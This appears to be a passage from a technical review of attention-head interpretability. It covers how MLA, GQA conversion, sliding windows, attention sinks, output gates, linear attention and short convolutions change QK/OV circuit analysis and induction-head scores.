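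To find out what the latent vector contains, they trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict properties of a token from it and from the full residual stream. These are the results at layer 12:

| Property | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token a story character? | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech (7 classes) | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token is it? | 73.4% | 96.5% |
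| Position in the passage (16 bins) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Which token comes next? | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The latent vector appears to contain some information about position, though less than the full stream. S and colleagues conclude that it keeps content and discards position, which they describe as decodable at near-chance accuracy. But accuracy was between 13% and 22% at the eight layers they probed. Chance for 16 equal bins is 6.25%, so the highest accuracy, 21.7%, is about three and a half times chance. Position was also hard to decode from the full stream, as we should expect in a model that uses RoPE.

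Some of that information could be about content rather than position. If the passages begin at the start of a story, a stock opening such as "Once upon a time" would reveal a token's position. The character result is also hard to interpret, because the paper's table gives no baseline. If most tokens are not characters, a probe could score highly by always predicting "no".

The latent vector also loses content, and the token can be identified from it 23 percentage points less often than from the residual stream. For studying individual heads, this matters more than position does, because an induction head has to match and copy exact tokens.

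S and colleagues further report that the model underuses its latent vector. In each layer, they counted the singular values of $W_{DKV}$ needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares, and the average was 58.8 out of 128. They call this count the effective rank, which differs from the measure Yang and colleagues used to label heads. A weak direction in $W_{DKV}$ can still matter if the later gains and up-projections amplify it, so the products $W_{UK}^hW_{DKV}$ and $W_{UV}^hW_{DKV}$ would be a better guide to what heads use.

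Their last experiment ranked layers by importance, and layer 15 came first. They added noise to the embeddings of early tokens, measured how far each layer's latent vectors moved, and multiplied this by the drop in the probability of the right answer. That drop is one number for the whole run, so it scales every layer's score equally. A layer can therefore score highly because noise disturbs it, even if the answer doesn't depend on it. S and colleagues call the measure correlational and propose a causal version as future work, which would put clean latent vectors back into a noisy run.

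It is also unclear how closely the model follows DeepSeek's design. The paper's equations give each head its own RoPE key, while DeepSeek-V3 shares one across heads. The paper reports a cache 81% smaller than MHA's, which matches neither design if values have 64 dimensions, since separate keys would reduce it by 75% and a shared key by 86%. Separate keys would let each head read position from its own directions of the residual stream, so the choice affects what the head scores mean.

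### Larger models, and converting GQA to MLA

Few studies examine individual heads in the large MLA models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). No published study appears to have labelled or ablated single heads in a full-size DeepSeek model. The closest evidence comes from engineers who convert one kind of attention into another and measure what the model loses.

Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) proved in *TransMLA* that any GQA layer can be rewritten as MLA with the same cache size, though their proof leaves out RoPE. They copy each shared key matrix once for every query head that uses it and stack the copies. The stack has no more independent rows than the original matrices, so it factors exactly into one down-projection and a set of up-projections. Serret and colleagues describe a simpler factoring, in which the latent vector is the list of all the KV heads' keys and values, and each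 query head's up-projections pick out the entries it needs.

GQA without RoPE is a special case of MLA in which heads in the same group have equal up-projections. Converting such a model to MLA leaves every QK and OV circuit unchanged. Converting MLA to GQA does not work in general, because MLA heads can all have different keys.

Training can then make the heads of a former group diverge. Meng and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 models and fine-tuned only the key and value matrices. The converted models reached a lower loss than the originals and did better on mathematics and code. Meng and colleagues attribute these gains to the way they factored the matrices. The extra freedom alone made almost no difference on GSM8K, where a version that started from identity up-projections scored 82.11%, compared with 81.96% for the GQA model.

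RoPE makes the conversion approximate because an ordinary GQA head rotates all its key dimensions, while MLA has only one small rotary key, shared by all heads. Meng and Pan describe a later version of the TransMLA method that first aligns the rotations of the different KV heads, then keeps 64 rotary dimensions and compresses the rest. In LLaMA-3-8B, this reduced the cache from 2048 to 576 numbers per token and layer. Without retraining, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 6.14 to 25.77, and average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 69.0% to 56.0%.

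Meng and Pan's own variant, which gives more weight to hard-to-predict tokens, reached a perplexity of 18.57. After training on 30 billion tokens and a short fine-tuning, its average accuracy recovered to 69.0%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, remained 4.5 points below the original's. Neither paper checks whether heads kept their roles, nor did Jin and colleagues in their merging experiment.

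Meng and Pan also did the reverse, making MLA heads share keys and values. In DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, they sorted each layer's 128 heads into 8 groups of 16 and gave each group one content key and one value, still computed from the original latent vector. Each head kept its own queries and output matrix, adjusted to fit the shared key and value.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
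| Heads per layer | 128 | 20 |
| Groups after merging | 8 | 4 |
| Average accuracy on eight tasks | 77.84 → 77.79 | 71.77 → 68.22 |
| Perplexity | 3.21 → 6.05 | 11.39 → 11.10 |

With no retraining, DeepSeek's perplexity almost doubled, so the differences between heads do matter for predicting ordinary text. Its task accuracy hardly changed, which on its own might suggest that the 128 separate keys are mostly redundant. GLM-4.7-Flash showed the opposite pattern, with lower accuracy and slightly better perplexity. Neither measure alone is a safe sign that heads still do what they did before.

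Some of the heads do overlap. Grouping DeepSeek's heads by the similarity of their keys and values, instead of by their order in the layer, lowered the merged model's perplexity from 8.19 to 6.21, before hard tokens were given extra weight. A study of single heads in DeepSeek-V3.1 could start from these groups and test whether heads in the same group also have similar attention patterns and similar effects when ablated.

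Newer models mix these designs. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that expands one normalised latent vector into 16 KV heads, with a rotary key shared by all of them. Query heads on the same KV head share its up-projections, so the GQA rules apply within each group. The 512-direction argument applies to the whole layer, with 512 replaced by that model's latent size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduced layers that also compress the cache across tokens, so that one stored entry covers several of them, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a revised version in most of its layers. In such layers, a key no longer corresponds to a single $x_j$, so the QK and OV formulas above need an extra step that describes how the model combines the tokens.

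## How do sliding windows, attention sinks and output gates distort head scores?

GQA and MLA change a head's key and value matrices. Many recent models also use sliding windows, which limit the tokens a head can see, attention sinks, which change what its attention weights add up to, or output gates, which change how much of its output reaches the residual stream. These leave the QK and OV matrices in place, but they can raise or lower a head's score even when the head matches and copies exactly as before. Researchers chose the usual cutoffs, such as an induction score of 0.3, for heads that see the whole text and whose weights sum to one.

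### Local and global layers

In sliding-window attention, a head can attend only to the most recent tokens, and every older token gets a weight of exactly zero. Most models that use it mix local layers, which have this window, with global layers, whose heads can attend to the whole preceding context. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pattern of five local layers, each with a 1,024-token window, followed by one global layer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models whose layers alternate between 128-token windows and full attention. The larger model has 36 layers, so 18 are global.

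Gemma 3's local and global layers also use different RoPE bases, 10,000 in local layers and 1 million in global ones. The base determines how fast the pairs of dimensions rotate. The slowest pair takes roughly 60,000 tokens to complete a turn in a local layer and several million in a global layer. The matrix $W_{QK}(\delta)$ at a distance of 500 tokens, for example, therefore involves a different rotation in each kind of layer. Bento's score $\rho$, which measures how much RoPE changes a head's matching with distance, would generally be lower for a global head than for a local head with identical weights. In a local layer, the average over distances should also stop at the edge of the window.

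### How far information travels through stacked windows

A local head can still receive information from a token outside its window if earlier layers have moved that information to a token inside it. If each layer reaches back $r$ tokens, information can travel at most $Lr$ tokens through $L$ local layers. A window of 1,024 tokens that includes the current token has $r = 1023$, so the five local layers between two global layers of Gemma 3 can carry information up to 5,115 tokens. The single local layer between two global layers of gpt-oss can carry it 127 tokens. Definitions of window size differ by one token, and *RATTENTION* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula in which a window of size $w$ covers $w+1$ tokens.

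Little information travels the full distance. Suppose each layer attends evenly across its window. The distance travelled is then a sum of $L$ independent steps, each between 0 and $r$ tokens, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{Lr}{2},\qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{L\,r(r+2)}{12}}$$

For Gemma 3's five local layers, this gives about 2,560 tokens, plus or minus 660. Trained heads don't attend evenly, but a message still weakens at every step of a longer path. If each of five heads puts 30% of its attention on the token that carries the message, 0.24% of the original weight is left at the end. This may be part of why Wang and colleagues say it is often inadequate to choose a window size that, multiplied by the number of layers, covers the context.

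Global layers remove this limit for the model as a whole. A global head can copy a distant fact to a nearby position, where local heads in later layers can use it. The tokens a local head attends to may therefore contain information from outside its window.

### An induction test at several distances

The usual induction test repeats a block of random tokens. *FlexModel* (2023), a framework for studying large models spread over several machines, used 50-token blocks and scored each head by its attention to the token 49 positions back, which is the one that followed the current token's previous occurrence. With 200-token blocks, this target is 199 positions back, outside the window of gpt-oss's local heads, so a local head scores exactly zero even though it might score as a strong induction head with 50-token blocks. Gemma 3's local heads can attend to the target in both tests, but not once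 the blocks are longer than about 1,024 tokens.

Windows can also raise a head's score by excluding other tokens from the softmax. Suppose a head gives the matching token a logit of 5 and every other token a logit of 0. The attention weight on the match is $e^5/(e^5+n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of visible tokens, which is 0.54 for 128 tokens and 0.27 for 400. With a threshold of 0.3, the head would therefore count as an induction head in a local layer of gpt-oss but not in a global layer at 400 tokens, even with identical parameters.

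A better test varies the distance and holds everything else fixed:

1. Fill a prompt of, say, 4,096 positions with random tokens that do not repeat. Choose the last token, A, and put one earlier copy of it in the prompt, followed by a token B that lies $d$ positions before the end.
2. Run the model with $d$ set to 16, 64, 127, 128, 129, 512, 1,023, 1,024, 1,025 and 2,048, with many random prompts for each.
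3. Record each head's attention from the last position to B. Subtract what it gives that position when the earlier A is replaced by another token, since some heads favour certain distances whatever the text.
4. Ablate the head at each distance and measure the change in the logit of B.

A local head's score should fall to zero at the edge of its window, whereas the score of a global head that works best at short range should decline gradually. A fair comparison should use distances within the local head's window and include each head's attention score for B before the softmax, which does not depend on how many other tokens the head can attend to.

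Only part of the induction circuit needs a global layer. A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one, so it can be in a local layer and feed an induction head in a later global layer. Ablating a local induction head may stop the model from continuing short-range repeats but have no effect on long-range ones.

### A step in Gemma 3's attention

A sliding window may have affected the attention that Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) measured in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 others, asked for the code, and measured how much attention each sentence received at the moment of answering. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, average attention was highest at the two ends of the text with 20 and 50 sentences, but showed a sharp step with 100. Llama-3-8B-Instruct,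 which uses full attention in every layer, had a smooth profile at all three lengths.

The prompt lengths support the window explanation. Ghaffari and colleagues mention about 5,400 tokens for 400 sentences, so 100 sentences are roughly 1,350 tokens and 50 are about 675. Only the longest prompt exceeds the 1,024-token window. They also averaged over all 272 heads of the Gemma model, and 232 of those are in local layers if the model follows the five-to-one pattern.

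As they acknowledge, the two models also differ in size, training, tokenization and other details, and they ran only ten trials per length. Plotting local and global layers separately would be a stronger test, as would adding neutral text before the question, which should move the step by the number of tokens added. Gemma found the code in all 30 trials, so the step in average attention did not prevent retrieval.

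### Separating local heads from retrieval heads

In models with full attention everywhere, most heads still rely mainly on nearby text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, wanted to identify the exceptions so that the others could run with a window. They put the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much attention each query head sends from the later copy to the earlier one:

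$$R_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N_{\text{late}}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N_{\text{late}}}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_{\text{early}}} A_{ij}^{h}$$

Here $\mathcal N_{\text{late}}$ and $\mathcal N_{\text{early}}$ are the positions of the two copies. Zhou and colleagues label the top 15% of heads as retrieval heads and limit the rest to an 8,192-token window plus the first four tokens. They found the scores stable enough to use a single document.

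The score counts attention to any part of the earlier copy, so it does not distinguish an induction head, which attends to the token *after* the current token's earlier occurrence, from a head that attends to that occurrence itself. It also does not measure whether either head copies anything.

Selecting a fixed share of the top-scoring heads also works poorly for models that already have windows. In Gemma-3-4B, 40 of the 272 heads, or 14.7%, are in global layers. If the two passages are more than 1,024 tokens apart, every local head scores zero, so the top 15% includes all the global heads regardless of what they do. The comparison should cover only heads in the global layers.

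Even in full-attention models, the labels lose some information. Zhou and colleagues tested RazorAttention, an earlier method that also keeps the full cache for only some heads and needs no further training. With the full cache kept for 15% of heads in a Qwen3 model, the average score on LongBench fell only from 53.80 to 52.98, but the score on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from different places, fell from 38.30 to 29.15.

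Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, asked a similar question about whole layers. To make gpt-oss-120b cheaper to run, they wanted to convert some of its 18 global layers to 8,192-token windows. They replaced one layer at a time and measured the damage in two ways, by the change in the model's final hidden states and by the drop in accuracy on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. They then used each measure to choose which layers to convert:

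| Global layers kept | Measure used to choose them | AA-LCR | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Hidden states | 17 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| 12 | AA-LCR accuracy | 37 | 90.0 | 79.4 |
| 9 | Hidden states | 8 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| 9 | AA-LCR accuracy | 14 | 88.1 | 78.9 |

The AA-LCR comparison is biased towards the second measure because AA-LCR guided the choice, but the second measure also did much better on AIME with nine global layers. Bercovich and colleagues explain that the hidden-state measure is biased towards local processing because predicting most tokens requires only nearby text.

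Measuring head ablations by average prediction error can also make a head that fetches distant information look unimportant. Google DeepMind found that even seven local layers per global layer barely affected perplexity, but that result is weak evidence of what the global heads do. The layer scores, which come from replacing one layer at a time, don't identify individual heads, since each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 query heads. They can also miss heads that back each other up across layers.

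### When an indexer chooses the visible tokens

DeepSeek-V3.2 replaces the fixed window with a learned choice. In each layer, a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the attention heads then see only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The score of token $j$ for the current token $i$ is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_m w_{i,m}\,\operatorname{ReLU}\big(q^{I}_{i,m}\cdot k^{I}_j\big)$$

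where $m$ runs over a few indexer heads, $w_{i,m}$ is a weight computed from the current token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out that these queries and keys come from separate projections, not from those of the main attention, and that all indexer heads share one key per token. An indexer head therefore has something like a QK circuit but no OV circuit, because it writes nothing to the residual stream.

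All 128 attention heads in a layer use the same selection of 2,048 tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the indexer is trained to match the layer's total attention, which is the sum of all heads' weights, rescaled to sum to one. Fewer than 2,048 tokens can each hold more than 1/2,048 of this total, so an indexer that matched it perfectly would select every such token. Each head contributes 1/128 of the total, so the selection would include any token that gets more than 1/16 of one head's attention. If a head spreads its attention thinly over thousands of tokens, even a perfect indexer could miss some of them.

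The real indexer is only an approximation. After a short warm-up, it trains only on the tokens it has selected, so it gets no direct signal about those it missed. Zhou and colleagues found that in the full-attention retrieval heads they studied, the top 2,048 of about 35,000 tokens held 64.2% of the attention. DeepSeek's heads may need fewer tokens, because DeepSeek trained the whole model for 944 billion tokens with selection switched on.

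Zeroing a head's output leaves that layer's indexer unchanged, so the ablation doesn't measure the indexer's role in selecting the token. If the indexer drops an induction target, every head in the layer scores zero on it. The ablation can also change which tokens later layers select, because their indexers read the residual stream that the head normally writes to. A composition score based on the heads' own QK circuits doesn't include this effect.

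Researchers can separate the two effects by recording which tokens are selected in a normal run and forcing the same selection in the ablated run. The remaining effect comes through everything except selection. To test the selection itself, they can force one token into or out of it for a whole layer. Patching the latent vector and the RoPE key no longer replaces everything a layer reads from a token, since the token's indexer key still reflects the original.

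With 2,048 tokens or fewer, the indexer excludes nothing and the heads behave like ordinary MLA heads. Short induction tests therefore don't show how a head behaves in a long document. *IndexCache* (2026) examines whether every layer needs its own indexer, and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) uses the overlap between different layers' selections. If several layers share one selection, omitting a token affects the heads in all of them.

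### Attention sinks

A head's softmax weights must sum to one, even when no token is useful to it. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, called an attention sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average in a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in layer 21. Scherlis's idealised induction head also attended to the first token by default.

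High attention to the first token is thus poor evidence that its content matters. Dropping that token and rescaling the other weights can also mislead. If a head gives 0.95 to the first token and 0.04 to a matching token, rescaling raises the matching token's share to 80%, but the head still copies only 4% of that token's value. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector $W_{OV}x_j$ gives a better idea of how much the head writes from each token.

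Sliding windows complicate the measurement of attention sinks. S and colleagues, for example, classified heads partly by their attention to the first token in 64-token passages. Local heads in gpt-oss can attend to that token throughout such a short passage, but not from positions beyond about 128 tokens, so a head's category could change with the length of the passage.

OpenAI gave each gpt-oss head a sink of its own, a learned number $b_h$ in the denominator of the softmax:

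$$A_{ij}^{h} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}^h}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}^h}}$$

The sink works like an extra token with a fixed score and a value of zero. The weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and the head can ignore all of them. In the earlier example with 128 visible tokens, adding a sink with $b_h = 6$ lowers the weight on the match from 0.54 to 0.22, below the 0.3 threshold. The weights on the visible tokens now sum to 0.41, and the match still gets 54% of that total.

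The share of visible attention is useful for comparing where gpt-oss and classic heads attend, while the raw weight determines how much a gpt-oss head copies. Code that rescales each row to sum to one loses the raw weights. Similarly, if a head's weights sum to 0.41 and are replaced with uniform weights that sum to one, the head writes more as well as reading from different positions. The formula in *PeekKV* for blocking a single token still holds, because the sink is just another token whose value is zero.

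### QK normalisation

Gemma 3 normalises queries and keys before taking their dot product, as Qwen3 does. This replaced the soft-capping of Gemma 2, which squashed large attention scores. If the normalisation gives each vector a length of $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat q_i\cdot\hat k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\cos\varphi_{ij}$$

where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the angle between them after the RoPE rotation. With 128 dimensions, scores lie between −11.3 and 11.3, although learned gains can change this range. Doubling a head's key matrix would sharpen its attention in a classic model but has no effect here. The overall size of $W_{QK}$ is therefore no longer a guide to how sharply a head attends, and a cutoff on raw attention scores does not carry over between models with and without normalisation.

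Composition scores already divide out the overall size of $W_{QK}$, but they miss part of the effect of normalising queries and keys. When a previous-token head adds information to a key, it also changes the key's length, so the normalisation rescales everything else in the key. To divide an attention score exactly among earlier components, a researcher has to record each query's and key's scale factor in a real run and hold it fixed, as with layer normalisation.

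### Output gates

An output gate multiplies a head's result by numbers between 0 and 1 just before the output matrix. The model computes these numbers from the current token's residual stream. Qwen3-Next has adopted output gates, according to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), which combines them with a DeepSeek-style indexer.

Qiu and colleagues trained the same 15-billion-parameter design with several kinds of gate:

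| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One number per dimension of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| One number per dimension, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| One number per dimension, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

In layer 21, the first kind of gate cut first-token attention from 83% to 4%. The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and the gate can reduce the head's output to nearly zero. This is consistent with the idea that heads attend to the first token as a way of contributing little to the output, which is unnecessary when a gate can do the same.

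Given Qiu and colleagues' result, researchers cannot use first-token attention to compare how active heads are in gated and ungated models. A gated head may attend strongly to a plausible token while its gate is almost closed, so a high induction score shows that the head finds the match, but not that it writes anything to the residual stream.

The gate also makes the OV circuit depend on the current token:

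$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\; W_O\,\operatorname{diag}(g_i)\,W_V\,x_j$$

With one gate number per head, $g_i$ only scales the OV circuit, and the eigenvalue test for copying gives the same answer. With one number per dimension, the answer can change. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W_OW_V$ are those of the small matrix $W_VW_O$. Suppose a two-dimensional head has

$$W_VW_O=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_i=(1,\,0.1)$$

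Without the gate, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head passes the test. The gate multiplies the second row by 0.1, and both eigenvalues then have a real part of −0.3. The test therefore has to use the gate values from the prompts of interest.

This dependence also lets a gated head that attends to "keep" avoid the "keep … in bay" error of classic heads. If the gate has a separate value for each dimension, it can let "mind" through after "in" and "bay" after "at".

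Zero ablation has the same effect before or after the gate, but mean ablation does not. If the head's output is replaced with its mean before the gate, the gate still varies with the prompt, so the head still passes on information. Replacing the gated output with its mean, just before the output matrix, removes that variation too.

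## Do linear-attention and state-space layers have heads in the same sense?

Plain linear attention has heads in almost the classic sense. Each head has exact QK and OV circuits and lacks only the softmax. The layers in current hybrid models add decay, error correction, short convolutions, normalisation and gates. In these layers, what a head copies from a token still comes mostly from fixed matrices, but how strongly it reads that token can depend on all the tokens in between. The meaning of "head" also varies by design, from one of thousands of single-number channels to a block with its own 128 × 128 memory.

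### Plain linear attention

A softmax head has to keep every past key, because it applies the exponential to each query-key product separately. Without the exponential, as Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, explain, the head can add up the past tokens before it knows the query and keep only the running total. At each token it does the following:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top,\qquad r_i = S_i\, q_i,\qquad \text{out}_i = W_O\, r_i$$

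The matrix $S_i$ is the recurrent state, and its size does not grow with the text. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives a weighted sum over past tokens:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j\le i} (q_i\cdot k_j)\; W_O\, v_j = \sum_{j\le i} \big(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\big)\; W_{OV}\, x_j$$

These are the same $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ as in MHA, with the same limits on rank. The eigenvalue test for copying, composition scores and frozen attention patterns all still apply. Some versions apply a fixed function to the queries and keys first, so $W_{QK}$ no longer gives the score directly. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also gives a version that divides by the sum of the weights, but the layers discussed below omit that step.

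Unlike softmax weights, the weights in these layers can be negative, so a head can subtract a token's value. They also need not sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight near zero when none is useful, and it doesn't need an attention sink.

Linear attention weights are also much less sharp than softmax weights. Suppose a matching token scores 5 and each of 127 other tokens scores 1. Softmax gives the match 30% of the attention, while linear attention gives it 5/132, or less than 4%. To retrieve one token cleanly, a linear head has to keep the other scores close to zero, which requires nearly orthogonal keys. A 128-dimensional key space can hold at most 128 exactly orthogonal keys.

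Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how this crowding limits recall. They studied a simplified layer that has to return the value stored with a given key. With embedding size $D$, state size $N$, $F$ stored facts and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the probability of success is roughly

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

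where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N = D = 128$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula predicts almost perfect recall of 100 facts, about 68% with 500 facts and 20% with 1,000. A linear head can therefore have exactly the right QK and OV circuits for induction and still fail in a long text, because other tokens crowd its memory.

The usual induction cutoff of 0.3 means little when the weights don't sum to a fixed total. A rough substitute is the matching token's share of the total absolute weight, reported with the sign of that token's weight.

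### Decay gates

Most recurrent layers let old information fade. At each token the model computes a gate $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the old state by it:

$$S_i = \alpha_i S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top,\qquad \text{weight of token } j = \Big(\prod_{l=j+1}^{i}\alpha_l\Big)\, q_i\cdot k_j$$

Mamba-2 works this way, though it is a state-space model and so comes from a different tradition with different terms. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) matches these terms to those of attention. The matrix B provides the keys, C the queries and X the values, and the gates act as a causal mask that the model computes from the text.

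A single gate per head leaves the QK circuit unchanged and only multiplies its result by a positive number. If every gate is 0.99, a token's weight falls to 37% of its original value after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. Such a head resembles a sliding-window head, except that its weights fade gradually and its range depends on the text. A low induction score at long range could mean that the head has lost access to the token, so the test at several distances is useful here too.

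A head's half-life, the number of tokens over which its gates halve the contents of its state, is a useful statistic. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stored the states of Qwen3.8-27B's recurrent heads at low precision and found that heads with longer half-lives accumulated larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.80. An error lasts as long as the other contents of the state, and an activation that a researcher patches into the state should too.

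Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot uses in Kimi Linear, has a separate gate for each key dimension. Ignoring its error correction, the QK circuit becomes $W_Q^\top \operatorname{diag}(g_{ij})\, W_K$, where $g_{ij}$ is the product of the gates between the two tokens. As with RoPE, this is a family of matrices instead of one, but which matrix applies depends on the tokens in between, whereas with RoPE it depends only on distance.

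### The delta rule

Plain linear attention can only add to its memory, so two values stored under the same key come back mixed together. DeltaNet avoids this with the delta rule. It looks up what the memory already returns for the new key and writes only a correction:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \beta_i\,\big(v_i - S_{i-1}k_i\big)\,k_i^\top$$

The model computes the write strength $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, from the current token. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3-Next, combines this rule with a decay gate.

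Suppose that two tokens write the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ under the same key $k$, which has length 1, and that a later query equals $k$. Without decay, the memory returns the following:

| Rule | After the first token | After the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $v_1$ | $v_1 + v_2$ |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 0.5$ | $0.5\,v_1$ | $0.25\,v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$ |

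In the last row, the memory returns $0.5\,v_1$ when the second token arrives. The correction is half of $v_2 - 0.5\,v_1$, which adds $0.5\,v_2$ and subtracts $0.25\,v_1$.

The weight on the first token drops from 1 to 0, or from 0.5 to 0.25, although its key, its value and the query are all unchanged. No fixed QK matrix can express this, because such a matrix receives only the two tokens it compares. With decay included, the weight on token $j$ is

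$$\beta_j\; k_j^\top\Big[\prod_{l=j+1}^{i}\alpha_l\,\big(I-\beta_l\, k_l k_l^\top\big)\Big]\,q_i$$

with the factors in text order. Each factor shrinks the memory and erases part of it along one later key.

A token can even receive weight when its key is orthogonal to the query. Take the keys $k_1 = (1,0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6,0.8)$, both written at full strength, and the query $(0,1)$. The first key's score with this query is zero, yet the head returns $-0.48\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2$. This happens because writing the second token's value cancels what $v_1$ already contributed along $k_2$, which affects every query that overlaps with $k_2$. Someone reading $W_Q^\top W_K$ would wrongly conclude that the head ignores the first token.

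The OV circuit carries over more directly. Values still enter the sum linearly, each with a single scalar weight, so $W_OW_V$ determines what the head copies just as before. Gated DeltaNet-2, one of the variants that Cerruti and colleagues compare, complicates this too, because its separate write gate for each value dimension makes the OV circuit depend on the source token.

There is another way to do the accounting. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, define a pseudo-value $u_j = \beta_j(v_j - S_{j-1}k_j)$, which is the correction that token $j$ actually writes. The delta rule then becomes plain linear attention over pseudo-values:

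$$r_i = \sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,u_j$$

In the pseudo-value form, the QK circuit is exact, but the OV circuit depends on context because $u_j$ includes contributions from earlier tokens' values. In the half-strength example, the pseudo-values are $0.5\,v_1$ and $0.5\,v_2 - 0.25\,v_1$, each with weight 1, and they add up to the same output. This form is useful for finding which positions a head matches, while the other is better for tracing which tokens' values reach the output.

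Deleting a token from such a head is also ambiguous. At full write strength, the example returns $v_2$. Subtracting the second token's contribution leaves zero, but skipping its write returns $v_1$ with a weight of 1. Skipping the write shows what the head would have done without the token.

Anyone recomputing these weights also needs the model's exact order of operations. Cerruti et al. and Yao et al. both decay the memory before looking up the old value. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) writes the lookup first. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.95$, a repeated key multiplies the old value's weight by 0.045 if the decay comes first and by −0.05 if the lookup comes first.

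### A convolution can replace a previous-token head

Recurrent layers usually pass their queries, keys and values through a short convolution, which replaces each channel's value at a token with a weighted sum of that channel's values at that token and the few before it, using learned weights that do not depend on the text. In Qwen3.5, the Gated DeltaNet layers use a convolution of width 4, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), so each key can contain information from the three preceding tokens. These layers have no RoPE and get local position information from the convolution instead.

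This is enough to do induction in a single layer. After *copper kettle beside the copper*, the steps are:

1. At "kettle", the convolution puts the preceding token, "copper", into the key and leaves "kettle" in the value. The layer stores the pair.
2. At the second "copper", the query describes the current token and matches the stored key.
3. The memory returns "kettle".

The convolution replaces the previous-token head by mixing the preceding token into each key just before the key enters the memory. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that one short convolution and one linear-attention layer are enough to recall many stored pairs, with no learned parameters beyond the embeddings. Olsson and colleagues had already found that the shortcut also works outside recurrent models, since a one-layer softmax model can learn induction if its keys mix in the preceding token.

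Koren and colleagues checked whether trained models use this solution. They removed the gates and activations from a one-layer Mamba so that they could write QK-like and OV-like matrices that act on *pairs* of neighbouring tokens. For clean recall, the QK-like matrix should connect the query's current token only with the previous token of the stored pair. The trained weights had almost exactly this structure, with all other blocks near zero. The model recalled nearly perfectly with a convolution of width 2 and failed completely without the convolution.

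Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found the same dependence in full Mamba models that had to recall one of 32 pairs. Performance rose sharply when they widened the convolution from one token to two, the smallest width that includes the previous token. Their interventions show that trained Mamba models do not always store the pair at the position expected from the textbook circuit.

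The convolution also makes the delta rule less important for recall. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares small models that differ only in whether they use a convolution and the delta rule's correction. The correction raised the recall score by about 0.3 without a convolution, but by only about 0.03 with one, where scores were close to the maximum with or without the correction.

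For reading circuits from weights, the convolution multiplies the number of matrices. If $f^Q_a$ and $f^K_b$ are the filter weights for a query taken from $a$ tokens back and a key taken from $b$ tokens back, each pair of lags has its own QK circuit:

$$W_{QK}^{(a,b)} = W_Q^\top\,\operatorname{diag}\big(f^Q_a\odot f^K_b\big)\,W_K$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A convolution of width 4 gives 16 such matrices per head, along with four OV circuits. Induction uses the matrix with $a=0$ and $b=1$, so computing only $W_Q^\top W_K$ will miss it. The formula is exact only if nothing nonlinear follows the convolution. Mamba-2 applies SiLU, a smooth nonlinear activation function, after the convolution, as *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes.

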